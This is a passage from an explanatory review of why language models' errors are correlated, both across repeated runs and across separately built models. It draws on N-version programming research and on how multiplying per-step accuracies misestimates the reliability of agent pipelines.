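| Qwen3 14B | 2.08 | 2.07 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.03 | 2.04 | 0.43 |

Even if a model's answers to a question are independent given that question, their errors may not average out to zero. If the answers scatter around a value 100 times too high, each of them repeats the same mistake.

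All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if pulled towards about a million. But this trend explained a median of only 17% of the shared variance, so most of the shared error was particular to the question. Raising the temperature spread the answers out more but changed a team's error by about 1% at most.

Averaging helped much more in one case. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, averaging thirty copies of gpt-oss-20b reduced the error by 21.7%, compared with 2.1% for the median model. The shared fraction for gpt-oss-20b was only 0.19, so its thirty answers were worth about 4.5 independent ones. The questions come from *Probing LLM World Models* (2025). According to Fortuna and Bertalanič, that paper found large gains for weak models and none for the strongest.

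The study covers small and medium-sized models with extended reasoning switched off, so its figures may understate how much a current reasoning model's answers vary.

### How often is a repeated answer wrong?

Ding's audit addresses the same question for answers that are either right or wrong. Its 53 students, from a graduate computer science course, wrote their own prompts and collected 265,000 answers to GPQA and AIME questions from three sizes of GPT-4.1.

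The full-size GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models on GPQA but not the most accurate. It reached 80% agreement on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement on 62% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Passing uncertain questions from the smaller model to the larger one would have increased confidence without improving accuracy.

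The level of agreement still gave some indication of whether the majority answer was right. Ding calculated the rank correlation between the two for 12 combinations of model, prompt and test. All 12 correlations were positive but modest, from 0.20 to 0.59. They were higher on AIME than on GPQA in every comparison, probably because wrong answers can vary much more on AIME.

GPT-4.1 often repeated its mistakes even when the prompts differed. On 28% of GPQA questions, every student who ran the model got a confidently wrong result, meaning at least 80% agreement with no more than 30% of answers correct. Each question had an average of only 2.5 students per condition, so "every student" often means two or three.

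The order of the options also affected the answers. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and ran them again. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer, judged by its content rather than its letter, on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models also chose the last option less often than the others, whatever it contained. Any such bias affects all fifty runs with the same layout, so part of their agreement comes from the prompt. Reordering the options between runs would reveal this effect.

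The audit has several weaknesses:

- The students may have shared code, and they did not record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison with recorded versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 was again the more consistent of the two models tested, with the same accuracy as the smaller one.
- Most of the runs asked for an answer without step-by-step reasoning. With a prompt that asked for it, GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on 28% of its high-agreement GPQA answers, compared with 39% without.
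- Nearly all of the data come from one family of models. In a small check with ten answers per question, high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- Some of the GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vote of 25 answers beats a single answer on yes-or-no questions, using five open-weight models. On 100 factual questions, the vote changed accuracy by between 0 and 6 percentage points, depending on the model. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, a single answer was right only 10% to 28% of the time, and the vote's effect ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2. When a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question more than half the time, a larger vote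 makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 also made little difference, changing the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

### Three observers with the same blind spots

In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) studied copies that act as backups for one another. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Each of four players followed one of two secret conventions. Under the first, a colour hint meant to play the newest card it referred to, and a number hint meant to keep the cards. The second reversed these meanings.

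In Beaumaster and Schrater's experiment, language models read a transcript of a game's first two rounds and inferred which convention each player followed. Each player has three teammates who need to know this, and the team does worst when all three get it wrong, so they are redundant components. The researchers ran each model four times on each of 250 games and used a different run for each teammate's inference.

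For the four Claude models, all three observers were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, it was 3.5 times as often. The table covers only players who had received a hint, because the transcript contained no evidence about the others.

| Model | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Equivalent independent observers |
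|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 12% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% | 9% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.2% | 1.11 |

The last column gives the number of independent observers, each as accurate as the model, who would all be wrong together as often as the copies are. It serves the same purpose as the effective number of votes, but it is calculated from the rate of joint failure instead of the correlation.

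In the bottom row, three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong 9% of the time. If the model had the same 11% chance of misreading every player, this rate would be about 0.1%. If it always misread the same 11% of players and no others, the rate would be 11%, which is close to the observed result. When one run of Opus 5.5 misread a player, the other three runs also did so 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Opus 5.5, the more accurate model, made far fewer mistakes that varied between runs, but only somewhat fewer that every run repeated. A designer who calculated the joint failure rate from its accuracy, assuming independent errors, would underestimate it by a factor of about 60.

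The models failed together more often than independence would predict, mostly because some players were hard for every model to read. A statistical model based only on each player's difficulty and each language model's accuracy predicted joint failures at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. Copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as the statistical model predicted, so they also shared weaknesses specific to Opus 5.5.

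For players who had received no hint, most runs gave the convention that the prompt listed first. When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions of the two conventions but kept their labels, most of these default answers followed the label. As with the order of options in Ding's audit, the prompt triggered a tendency that the copies shared. For players who had received hints, Opus 5.5 at its maximum reasoning setting used 13 times as many tokens per answer but was no more accurate, and three copies were worth 1.10 observers.

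The experiments used a single family of prompts. They also had only two conventions, so any two observers who were wrong had to agree with each other. The size of the effect could be quite different in tasks with more than one possible wrong answer.

### Which mistakes vary from run to run?

The proportion of repeated errors depends on the task. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's wrong default answer. They tested nine models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on short science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors, much as they did in Hanabi.

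Changing the prompt may not expose such errors. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured whether models apply a concept the same way across related prompts. In a medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after controlling for benchmark performance.

Long tasks leave more room for variation. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family at least 30 times per question, on tasks that included science questions and software repairs. They divided each model's error into bias, the error of its average response, and variance, the deviation of single runs from that average. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This also held between longer and shorter runs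 on the same question, so differences in question difficulty don't fully explain it.

Hägele and colleagues' results on model size are consistent with those of Tan and colleagues. Larger Qwen3 models made more repetitive errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were, if anything, more varied, though that trend was noisy.

Resampling is therefore most useful for slips that can happen at any point in a long piece of work, such as a missed condition, an arithmetic error or a wrong step in a software repair. It does little for a missing fact, or for a misreading that the weights and the prompt make likely every time. Even when errors vary, a vote finds the right answer only if that answer is more common than any single wrong one. Some outputs, such as two different repairs to the same program, cannot be counted as votes for the same answer, so extra runs help in those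 cases only if a test can identify an attempt that works.

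## Why do separately built models fail on the same items?

Separately built models can fail on the same items because the items themselves are hard, or because developers use similar text, methods and components. Researchers have some evidence for each explanation but have not measured how much each contributes. Decades ago, software engineers found that programs written separately also failed on the same inputs.

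In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most versions give. The idea comes from hardware, where a spare part helps because two parts seldom wear out at once. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this reasoning does not carry over directly to design mistakes. Cost long limited the method, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are trying it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

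### How uneven difficulty correlates failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analysed why separate work does not guarantee independent failure. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write from a specification. For any one item, here an input to the program, let q be the share of those programs that fail on it. Two versions picked separately at random both fail on that item with probability q². Over all items, the rate at which both fail is the average of q², which equals the square of the average plus the variance:

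P(both fail) = E[q]² + Var(q)

E[q] is the average failure rate, and Var(q) measures how much the failure rate differs between items. This is the same equation as for repeated runs of one model, with programs in place of runs.

Suppose that 80% of items have a q of 0.01 and the other 20% have a q of 0.46.

| Items | Share of all items | One version fails | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 1% | 0.01% |
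| Hard | 20% | 46% | 21.16% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 4.24% |

If failures were independent, both versions would fail on 1% of items. The other 3.24% is the variance of q. Dividing it by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 gives an error correlation of 0.36. When one version fails on an item, the other fails on it 42% of the time, because the first failure makes it likely that the item is hard.

A variance cannot be negative, so in this model two versions drawn from the same population never do better than independence. They match it only if every item has the same q.

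The value of q depends on both the item and who might write the program. If every programmer had learned geometry from the same faulty textbook, q would be high on the affected items, even if students of another textbook found them easy. The equation holds whatever makes q vary, so it can't be used to identify the cause.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the analysis to versions built by two different methods, A and B. Each method has its own failure probability on each item:

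P(both fail) = E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B)

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. Suppose each method has a failure probability of 0.46 on 20% of items and 0.01 on the rest, as before, but the items hard for A are easy for B, and vice versa. Each method still fails on 10% of items, but both fail on only 0.19%, less than the 1% expected under independence.

In principle, different methods can therefore fail together less often than independent ones would, but only if they are weak on different items. Language models seldom are. Gorbett and colleagues trained two types of simple classifier to judge claims from models' internal activity, then measured how the errors correlated between models in 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. The correlation was positive in every combination with one type of classifier and in 89% with the other.

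### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

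Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. On two cases, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from Irvine failed on all of the same cases, although it failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall.

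A vote among three programs would still have helped a great deal, but far less than if their failures had been independent. The last row is derived from each program's published failure rate.

| System | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| Average single program | About 700 |
| Majority of three programs, as observed | About 40 |
| Majority of three programs, if independent | About 1 |

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, more than one programmer tested whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. Some programs also failed together because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the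 code. Two language models could likewise miss the same item for different reasons.

Knight and Leveson suggested two main explanations. Some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, or testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, so that the common ones remain. They thought an unclear specification was an unlikely cause, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Something similar to the second explanation could happen with language models. If developers find it easier to fix mistakes that other models do not make, the remaining mistakes will increasingly be shared ones. This would fit the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors, but it remains a conjecture.

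The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that most of the faults would have disappeared with a rigorous process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no sign that the critics' own experiments had tested for independence, and that their own programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs that included one of the critics and also rejected independence. In that experiment, the average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and a group of three on 0.02%.

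This account comes from one side of the argument. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk wrote in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that the correlation of faults was still open to debate. Knight and Leveson concluded that independence had failed for their programs, so calculations that assume it can overestimate reliability. They did not claim that N-version programming never works.

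### Is item difficulty enough to explain it?

How much item difficulty explains shared errors among language models depends on whether it means difficulty for people or for models. Kohli measured difficulty for people, using disagreement among human annotators. On one dataset, the panel of nine judges was 22 percentage points less accurate than a simulated panel of independent judges. Kohli attributed only 6.8% of this shortfall to difficulty when the items were sorted into three difficulty levels. With ten levels, the share was between 13% and 34% across three datasets. Even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

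Kohli's result is compatible with the reanalysis by Jo, Garg and Raghavan, in which difficulty accounted for most of the correlation. They estimated difficulty from models' own answers, so their measure is close to Eckhardt and Lee's q and already includes the effects of shared text and methods. Difficulty for people seems to explain only a small part of the correlation, and why some items are harder for models still needs to be explained.

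The direction of errors is another reason to think that difficulty alone doesn't explain why models fail on the same questions. In the Fermi study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, different models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same question. If they had simply had little idea of the answer, some would have guessed too high and others too low. Correlations between the models' average errors remained at 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers removed the models' common pull towards middle-sized estimates. Averaging the 15 models also did not reduce the typical overall bias, though it would have done so by a factor of almost four if each model had been biased up or down independently.

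Shared misinformation, a shared way of estimating, or the way the questions were written could produce this pattern. Fortuna and Bertalanič state that their correlations do not identify the cause.

### Do models share text and parts?

Shared training text is a plausible cause because developers draw on much of the same public writing. If that writing repeats a misconception or leaves out a fact, many models may make the same mistake. Direct evidence is scarce because developers seldom publish the full training text of their leading models, and Kim and colleagues had no measure of how much text two models shared.

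The evidence is clearer for models built from the same base model. Developers often train an existing model further, which can leave many of its original mistakes in place. On the HELM leaderboard, Kim and colleagues compared a Llama model that handles both text and images with the related text-only model. When both models missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, while the average for all pairs of models was 60%.

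The researchers' regression also links shared errors to a shared base architecture or developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to how often two models agreed when both were wrong, and a shared developer added 6.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. In the resume ratings, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

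Kim and colleagues describe their work partly as a test of the *component-sharing hypothesis*, which they take from Bommasani and colleagues (2022) and Toups and colleagues (2023). The hypothesis is that models built from the same components are more likely to give correlated outputs. The regression supports this, but also suggests that the known shared components explain only a modest part of the agreement. On Hugging Face, when two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures were both wrong, they still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, about three times the rate for random picks.

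Models may share components that are not public. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, and the first model can pick up the second's mistakes even if their architectures differ. A regression that records only developer and architecture would treat such models as unrelated. Distillation could explain some of the agreement between different companies' models, but high agreement does not show that distillation took place.

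Kim and colleagues also connect their results to *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model. One concern is that a single model could shut an applicant out of every job. They simulated hiring by up to 20 firms that used the same job description and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor matches for the job, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference. But the simulation shows that firms can reject many of the same people even when they don't all use the same model.

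### Do models from one family err more alike?

Most studies find that models from the same family (the same developer or line of models) make more similar errors than unrelated models, but the difference is usually small. It should be large if shared parts caused most of the correlation.

The largest difference comes from *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), which used seven models, each with three prompts, to judge whether product descriptions supported statements about the products. Its "within-family" pairs each consist of one model with two different prompts, so they measure similarity between copies of the same model. The table gives error correlations from this study and four others.

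| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Scarinci and colleagues | 0.53 (one model, two prompts) | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Liu | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The figures for Gorbett and colleagues come from one of their two classifiers of models' internal activity. The other gave correlations of 0.42 and 0.35. Both differences shrank but remained when the researchers left out families represented by a single model. Neither was statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size. Size may therefore explain part of the apparent family effect, but with only 72 comparisons left, the test could also have missed a real effect.

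Kohli's panel contained only two same-family pairs, so the small difference between same-family and cross-family correlations is uncertain. The three highest correlations were all between models from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Unusually high accuracy does not explain these correlations, because none of the five models involved was among the panel's two most accurate. The family difference was larger, about 0.11, when the same judges chose the better of two responses.

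Switching to another model in the same family reduces the correlation more than then switching to a different family. In Liu's study, the correlation was 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between different models from one family, and 0.47 between models from different families.

In both Liu's and Kohli's data, errors are about nine tenths as correlated between model families as within them. Most of what makes models fail together must therefore be shared across companies. It could lie in the items, in text that many developers use, or in training methods that have spread through the industry.

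### Could post-training create shared habits?

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, a stage called *post-training*. If developers reward similar behaviour, their models may pick up similar habits. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that models' outputs lacked variety and that training on human feedback made this worse. That result concerns variety within one model, so it does not show that such training makes two models share more mistakes.

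Gorbett and colleagues found a widespread tendency among models to accept claims too readily. At their usual threshold for accepting a claim, the two models in a pair both accepted the same 30% of false claims on average. This rate fell to 13% when the researchers raised each model's threshold so that the model accepted only as many claims as a classifier trained on its internal activity. Accepting claims too readily raises each model's error rate on false claims, so two models will accept more of the same false claims even if their errors are uncorrelated. The study did not test whether post-training caused this tendency.

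Shared errors seem to arise at least partly before a model turns its internal calculations into an answer. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity made errors with an average correlation of 0.28 or more, compared with 0.25 for the models' own answers. Training the classifiers on the same labelled examples seems to explain little of this correlation. When the researchers used separate examples for each classifier in a pair, the correlation fell by only 0.04 for one type of classifier and did not fall for the other. Post-training could still be a cause, because it also changes a model's internal activity.

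### Tempting answers and shared conventions

A hard question can make two language models fail together without making them choose the same wrong answer. Liu models shared failures and shared wrong answers separately. Each question has a difficulty, and a language model that gets it wrong has a probability s of choosing the most tempting wrong answer. In the example above, two components both fail on 4.24% of items. If s is 0.8, they both choose the tempting answer on 0.8 × 0.8 × 4.24% = 2.7% of items.

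Using values measured on seven benchmarks, Liu's formulas predicted how often a whole panel would agree on a wrong answer, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points. But they don't explain why models favor a particular wrong answer. Liu attributes the high rate on MMLU-Pro, 14%, to its ten-option format, which supposedly forces wrong answers to coincide. But more options make random matches less likely, so the format can't be the whole explanation. The models must have been drawn to a few of the options.

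Shared conventions can lead models to the same wrong answer. On GPQA, every model in the panel gave the same wrong answer to about six of the 198 questions. Liu found that the models were applying a familiar rule where it did not fit. In one case, they gave a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use. In another, they linked a feature in a light spectrum to the substance astronomers most often associate with it.

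Kohli's nine judges seem to have shared an idea of contradiction that differed from the human annotators' idea. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the items that all nine got wrong, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction".

In an example from Scarinci and colleagues, models read a product description for a wall clock that did not mention an alarm, then judged the statement that the clock had no alarm. The right label was "unknown", but the panel chose "correct". Many shoppers might draw the same conclusion, and the models could have learned to do so from human writing.

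As this example suggests, the possible causes overlap. A convention may be common in training text, post-training may reinforce it, and a question writer may turn it into a tempting wrong option. When causes combine this way, researchers can't assign each one a separate share of the correlation and expect the shares to add up to 100%.

### Which studies could identify a cause?

Comparing released models can show only that a feature is correlated with shared errors. Two models from one company may have similar training text, post-training, size and release dates, and a regression can control only for what researchers can measure. Reading through shared mistakes can suggest a cause, but it does not show that removing that cause would prevent them.

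Experiments that change one thing at a time provide stronger evidence. Knight and Leveson corrected the faults in their 27 programs so that they could switch the corrections on or off. Running a program with and without a correction shows which failures the corresponding fault causes. A language model has no single line of code to correct, but researchers can change how they train or question it.

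| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training text | How much text the two models share | Architecture, size and post-training |
| Shared base model | Whether both models start from the same weights | Later training |
| Distillation | Whether one model learns from the other's outputs | Starting weights and other training text |
| Post-training | Whether both models receive the same post-training | Base models |
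| Tempting wrong option | The wrong options | The question and the right answer |
| Shared convention | Whether the question states the required unit or definition | The rest of the question |

In each case, researchers would check whether the change affected the error correlation or how often the models agree when both are wrong. They would also need to compare models of similar accuracy, because error rates limit how high the correlation can be. The experiments in the first four rows require training several models. Using small models would be cheaper, but the results might not hold for much larger ones.

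The last two rows need only new versions of the questions, so researchers can run those experiments on existing models. Kohli used this approach to check the effect of the prompt. Changing the wording, label order or temperature changed the average error correlation by less than 0.01, so the original settings were probably not responsible for it. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72% to 69%. Kohli interprets this to mean that the models' shared ways of reasoning amplify their shared errors, but testing that explanation would require comparing the judges' written reasoning.

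## What goes wrong when the probabilities of subanswers are multiplied?

Multiplying the average accuracies of a pipeline's steps usually underestimates how often every step is right, because steps tend to fail on the same cases. But for a hard case, the product can be far too high. The product can also be too high if the estimates are overconfident or information is lost between steps, and too low if errors pass from one step to the next.

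### The chain rule and the simple product

The *chain rule* of probability gives the exact chance that every step in a series is right. For three steps:

P(all right) = P(1 right) × P(2 right, given 1 right) × P(3 right, given 1 and 2 right)

The probability that two steps are both right is the probability that step 1 is right times the probability that step 2 is right when step 1 is right. This holds whether or not the steps are independent. A pipeline that multiplies separate accuracies instead uses the probability that step 2 is right over all cases, which equals the probability that it is right when step 1 is right if the steps are independent.

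Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a coin flip to show how far the product of the steps' confidences can be from an agent's actual success rate. Suppose an agent must complete two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% in each step is calibrated, meaning that steps with this confidence succeed half the time. The product is 25%, but the agent succeeds 50% of the time. If step 1 instead succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the agent never succeeds.

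The accuracies of the individual steps only limit the probability that every step is right to a range, whose ends are called the *Fréchet bounds*. This probability can't be higher than the accuracy of the least accurate step. It is lowest when no two steps fail on the same case, because their failure rates then add up. For example, if five steps are each right 90% of the time and all fail on the same 10% of cases, all five are right 90% of the time. If each fails on a different 10%, all five are right only 50% of the time. Multiplying the accuracies gives 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%, which is one possibility within this range.

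In longer pipelines, the true success rate can differ even more from the product. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that when each step is 99% accurate, the product falls below one half at 69 steps. The true rate for those 69 steps could be anywhere from 31% to 99%. The paper treats the product only as a baseline, because dependence between steps can move the true rate in either direction and an agent may recover from a mistake.

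### Five steps on easy and hard cases

In the earlier mixture of easy and hard items, a component failed on 1% of the easy items and 46% of the hard ones. Now suppose each case goes through five serial steps, such as answering five subquestions about one firm's tax position, all of which become harder if the firm's accounts are messy. Among cases of equal difficulty, the steps fail independently.

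| Cases | Share of all cases | One step right | All five right | Product of average accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 99% | 95% | 59% |
| Hard | 20% | 54% | 4.6% | 59% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 77% | 59% |

The product, 59%, is 18 percentage points too low overall and 36 points too low for easy cases. For hard cases it is almost 13 times too high. A pipeline that reports 59% for every case would succeed more often than that on average, but it would fail on nearly all of the hard cases.

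The chain rule shows where the extra successes come from. If the first step is right, the case is more likely to be easy, so the second step is right 93.6% of the time instead of 90%. When all earlier steps are right, the third, fourth and fifth steps are right 95.9%, 97.2% and 98.0% of the time. Multiplying these four figures by the first step's 90% gives the true rate, 77%.

Lin and colleagues derive a formula for each of these increases. Let p be a step's accuracy over all cases, R the share of cases in which every earlier step was right, and c the correlation between this step being right and all the earlier ones being right. Then:

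conditional accuracy − p = c × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R)

For the second step, this is 0.36 × 0.3 × 0.333 = 0.036, which matches the rise from 90% to 93.6%. The last factor grows as the share of runs without a mistake falls, so a given correlation has a larger effect late in a long pipeline.

If differences in difficulty affect every step in the same direction, the product is always too low overall. For the two methods with opposite weaknesses, the product is 81%, which is slightly too high because both are right on only 80.2% of cases.

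When errors are positively correlated, the probability of succeeding on every step is usually higher than the product of the steps' success probabilities. Correlation increases the variance of the number of failures. If the average number stays the same, this usually means that failures are concentrated in fewer runs, which leaves more runs with none. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) correctly derives the increase in variance but argues that correlation makes success on every step less likely. For five steps with 90% accuracy that always fail together, the paper's formula gives a success rate of at most 25%, but the true rate is 90%.

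With more than two steps, positive correlations between pairs do not guarantee that the product is too low, although shared difficulty does.

### Serial steps gain and redundant components lose

Correlated failures help serial steps but harm redundant components, as with components A and B in the 100-item example. The next table shows both designs on the mixture of easy and hard cases. The voters answer yes-or-no questions, so wrong votes always agree.

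| Outcome | If failures were independent | With shared hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| All five serial steps right | 59% | 77% |
| Majority of five voters wrong | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| All five attempts at one step wrong | 0.001% | 0.4% |

A single voter is wrong 10% of the time, so a majority of five hardly improves on it.

Some designs assume independence both between steps and between the agents that vote on each step. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a task into small actions, running each on several models and taking the majority answer. By its calculations, a model with 99% accuracy per step would complete a 100-step workflow only 36.6% of the time, and voting among five agents with a 5% error rate would reduce the error to 0.11%. The paper states the independence assumption, justifies it by the use of different random seeds and temperatures, and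 also considers correlated errors.

If the steps share hard cases, a single model succeeds more often over many steps than the first calculation suggests, and voting helps less than the second suggests. Both mistakes make voting look more valuable than it is. In the five-step example, voting at every step would raise the success rate from 59% to 96% if errors were independent, but only from 77% to 81% if the steps share hard cases.

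### Inherited errors

Steps can fail on the same hard cases without affecting one another. In many pipelines, though, a wrong answer from an early step also becomes input to later steps. How this affects the product of the probabilities depends on how the designer measured each step's accuracy.

Suppose each of five steps is right 90% of the time when its input is correct, and always wrong after an earlier mistake. The product of the five 90% accuracies, 0.9⁵ or about 59%, is exactly the probability that all five steps are right. Later mistakes don't reduce it because they occur only in runs that have already failed.

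The steps have accuracies of 90%, 81%, 73%, 66% and 59% when measured during complete runs. Multiplying these gives 21%, because the product counts the first mistake again at every later step.

*Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) calls the product an "intuition pump" and warns that the true rate can be lower when one wrong assumption causes a cascade. A cascade can add many errors to an output that already contains one, which matters if someone has to find and fix them, but it cannot make a fully correct output less likely than the chain rule implies.

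*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of accuracy. It tested language models on chains of tool calls in which each call used the previous call's result. The model continued from a correct history in one condition and from its own earlier calls in the other.

| Model, on tasks with six calls | Calls right, correct history | Calls right, own history |
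|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 18% |
| Allam 2 7B | 48% | 15% |

Each model lost about 70% of its accuracy to its own earlier mistakes. But the scoring made it impossible to recover from a mistake. A call counted as right only if it matched the correct run, and because the tools used hidden constants, a model with a wrong number could not work out the right one. None of the 869 calls made after a mistake counted as right.

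Noorain and colleagues then rescored the calls, counting each one as correct if it followed from the number the model actually had, even if that number was wrong. By this standard, accuracy after a mistake was only about 15% lower for Llama and 32% lower for Allam in relative terms, with wide margins of error. Most of the loss therefore came from correct calculations on wrong inputs. Both models are small, and a larger one, Qwen3.6 27B, made no mistakes in 298 calls.

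### Confidence figures with a shared bias

Even if the steps are independent, multiplication magnifies any bias their confidence figures share. Suppose a pipeline assigns 95% confidence to steps that are right 90% of the time. After five steps, the product is 77% when it should be 59%. After 20 steps, it is 36% when it should be 12%, about three times the correct value. Confidence figures that are too low make the product too low in the same way.

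A shared bias can hide the effect of shared difficulty. In the mixture of easy and hard cases, a confidence of 95% at every step gives a product of 77%, which is also the true success rate over all cases. Someone who checked only the average would find no error, even though 77% is much too low for easy cases and about 17 times too high for hard ones.

Lin and colleagues separate the error in the product into a part due to the confidence figures and a part due to dependence between the steps. When each step's success is positively correlated with the success of all the steps before it, the product of the true accuracies underestimates the pipeline's success rate. Such dependence can't explain a large overestimate, so the confidence figures are the first thing to check when one occurs.

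| Fault | Product compared with the true rate |
|---|---|
| All steps find the same cases hard | Too low overall, too high for hard cases |
| Steps inherit errors, accuracies measured on correct inputs | Exact if the steps are otherwise independent and no later step repairs a mistake |
| Steps inherit errors, accuracies measured in complete runs | Too low |
| Confidence figures are all too high | Too high, increasingly so with more steps |

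### When can the confidences for one case be multiplied?

The product gives the right probability for a single case if three conditions hold:

1. The final answer is right exactly when every step is right.
2. Each confidence is accurate for cases like this one, not just on average over all cases.
3. The steps are independent once the information behind the confidences is known. Alternatively, each confidence is the probability that the step is right given that all earlier steps were, as in the chain rule.

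In the mixture, confidences of 99% on easy cases and 54% on hard ones meet these conditions. Multiplying each over the five steps gives 95% and 4.6%, which are correct. A confidence of 90% on every case is calibrated, but it doesn't reflect whether a case is easy or hard, which affects all of its steps.

A pipeline can usually estimate only roughly how hard a case is. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of easy cases and 90% of hard cases. Each step is then right on 97.8% of the cases labelled easy and 67.8% of those labelled hard, and the pipeline uses these figures as its confidences.

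| Label | Product of five confidences | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89% | 93% |
| Hard | 14% | 32% |
| All cases | 70% | 77% |

Both products are too low because each group still contains both easy and hard cases. But the overall gap has shrunk from 18 points to 7, and the pipeline can now distinguish many of the hard cases from the easy ones.

The other way to meet the third condition is to ask for conditional confidences. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores each response given all the earlier questions and responses. The method flags the whole answer if any step looks doubtful, rather than multiplying the scores. Using the least certain step's confidence for the whole answer would mean assuming the upper Fréchet bound, where the steps' failures overlap as much as possible.

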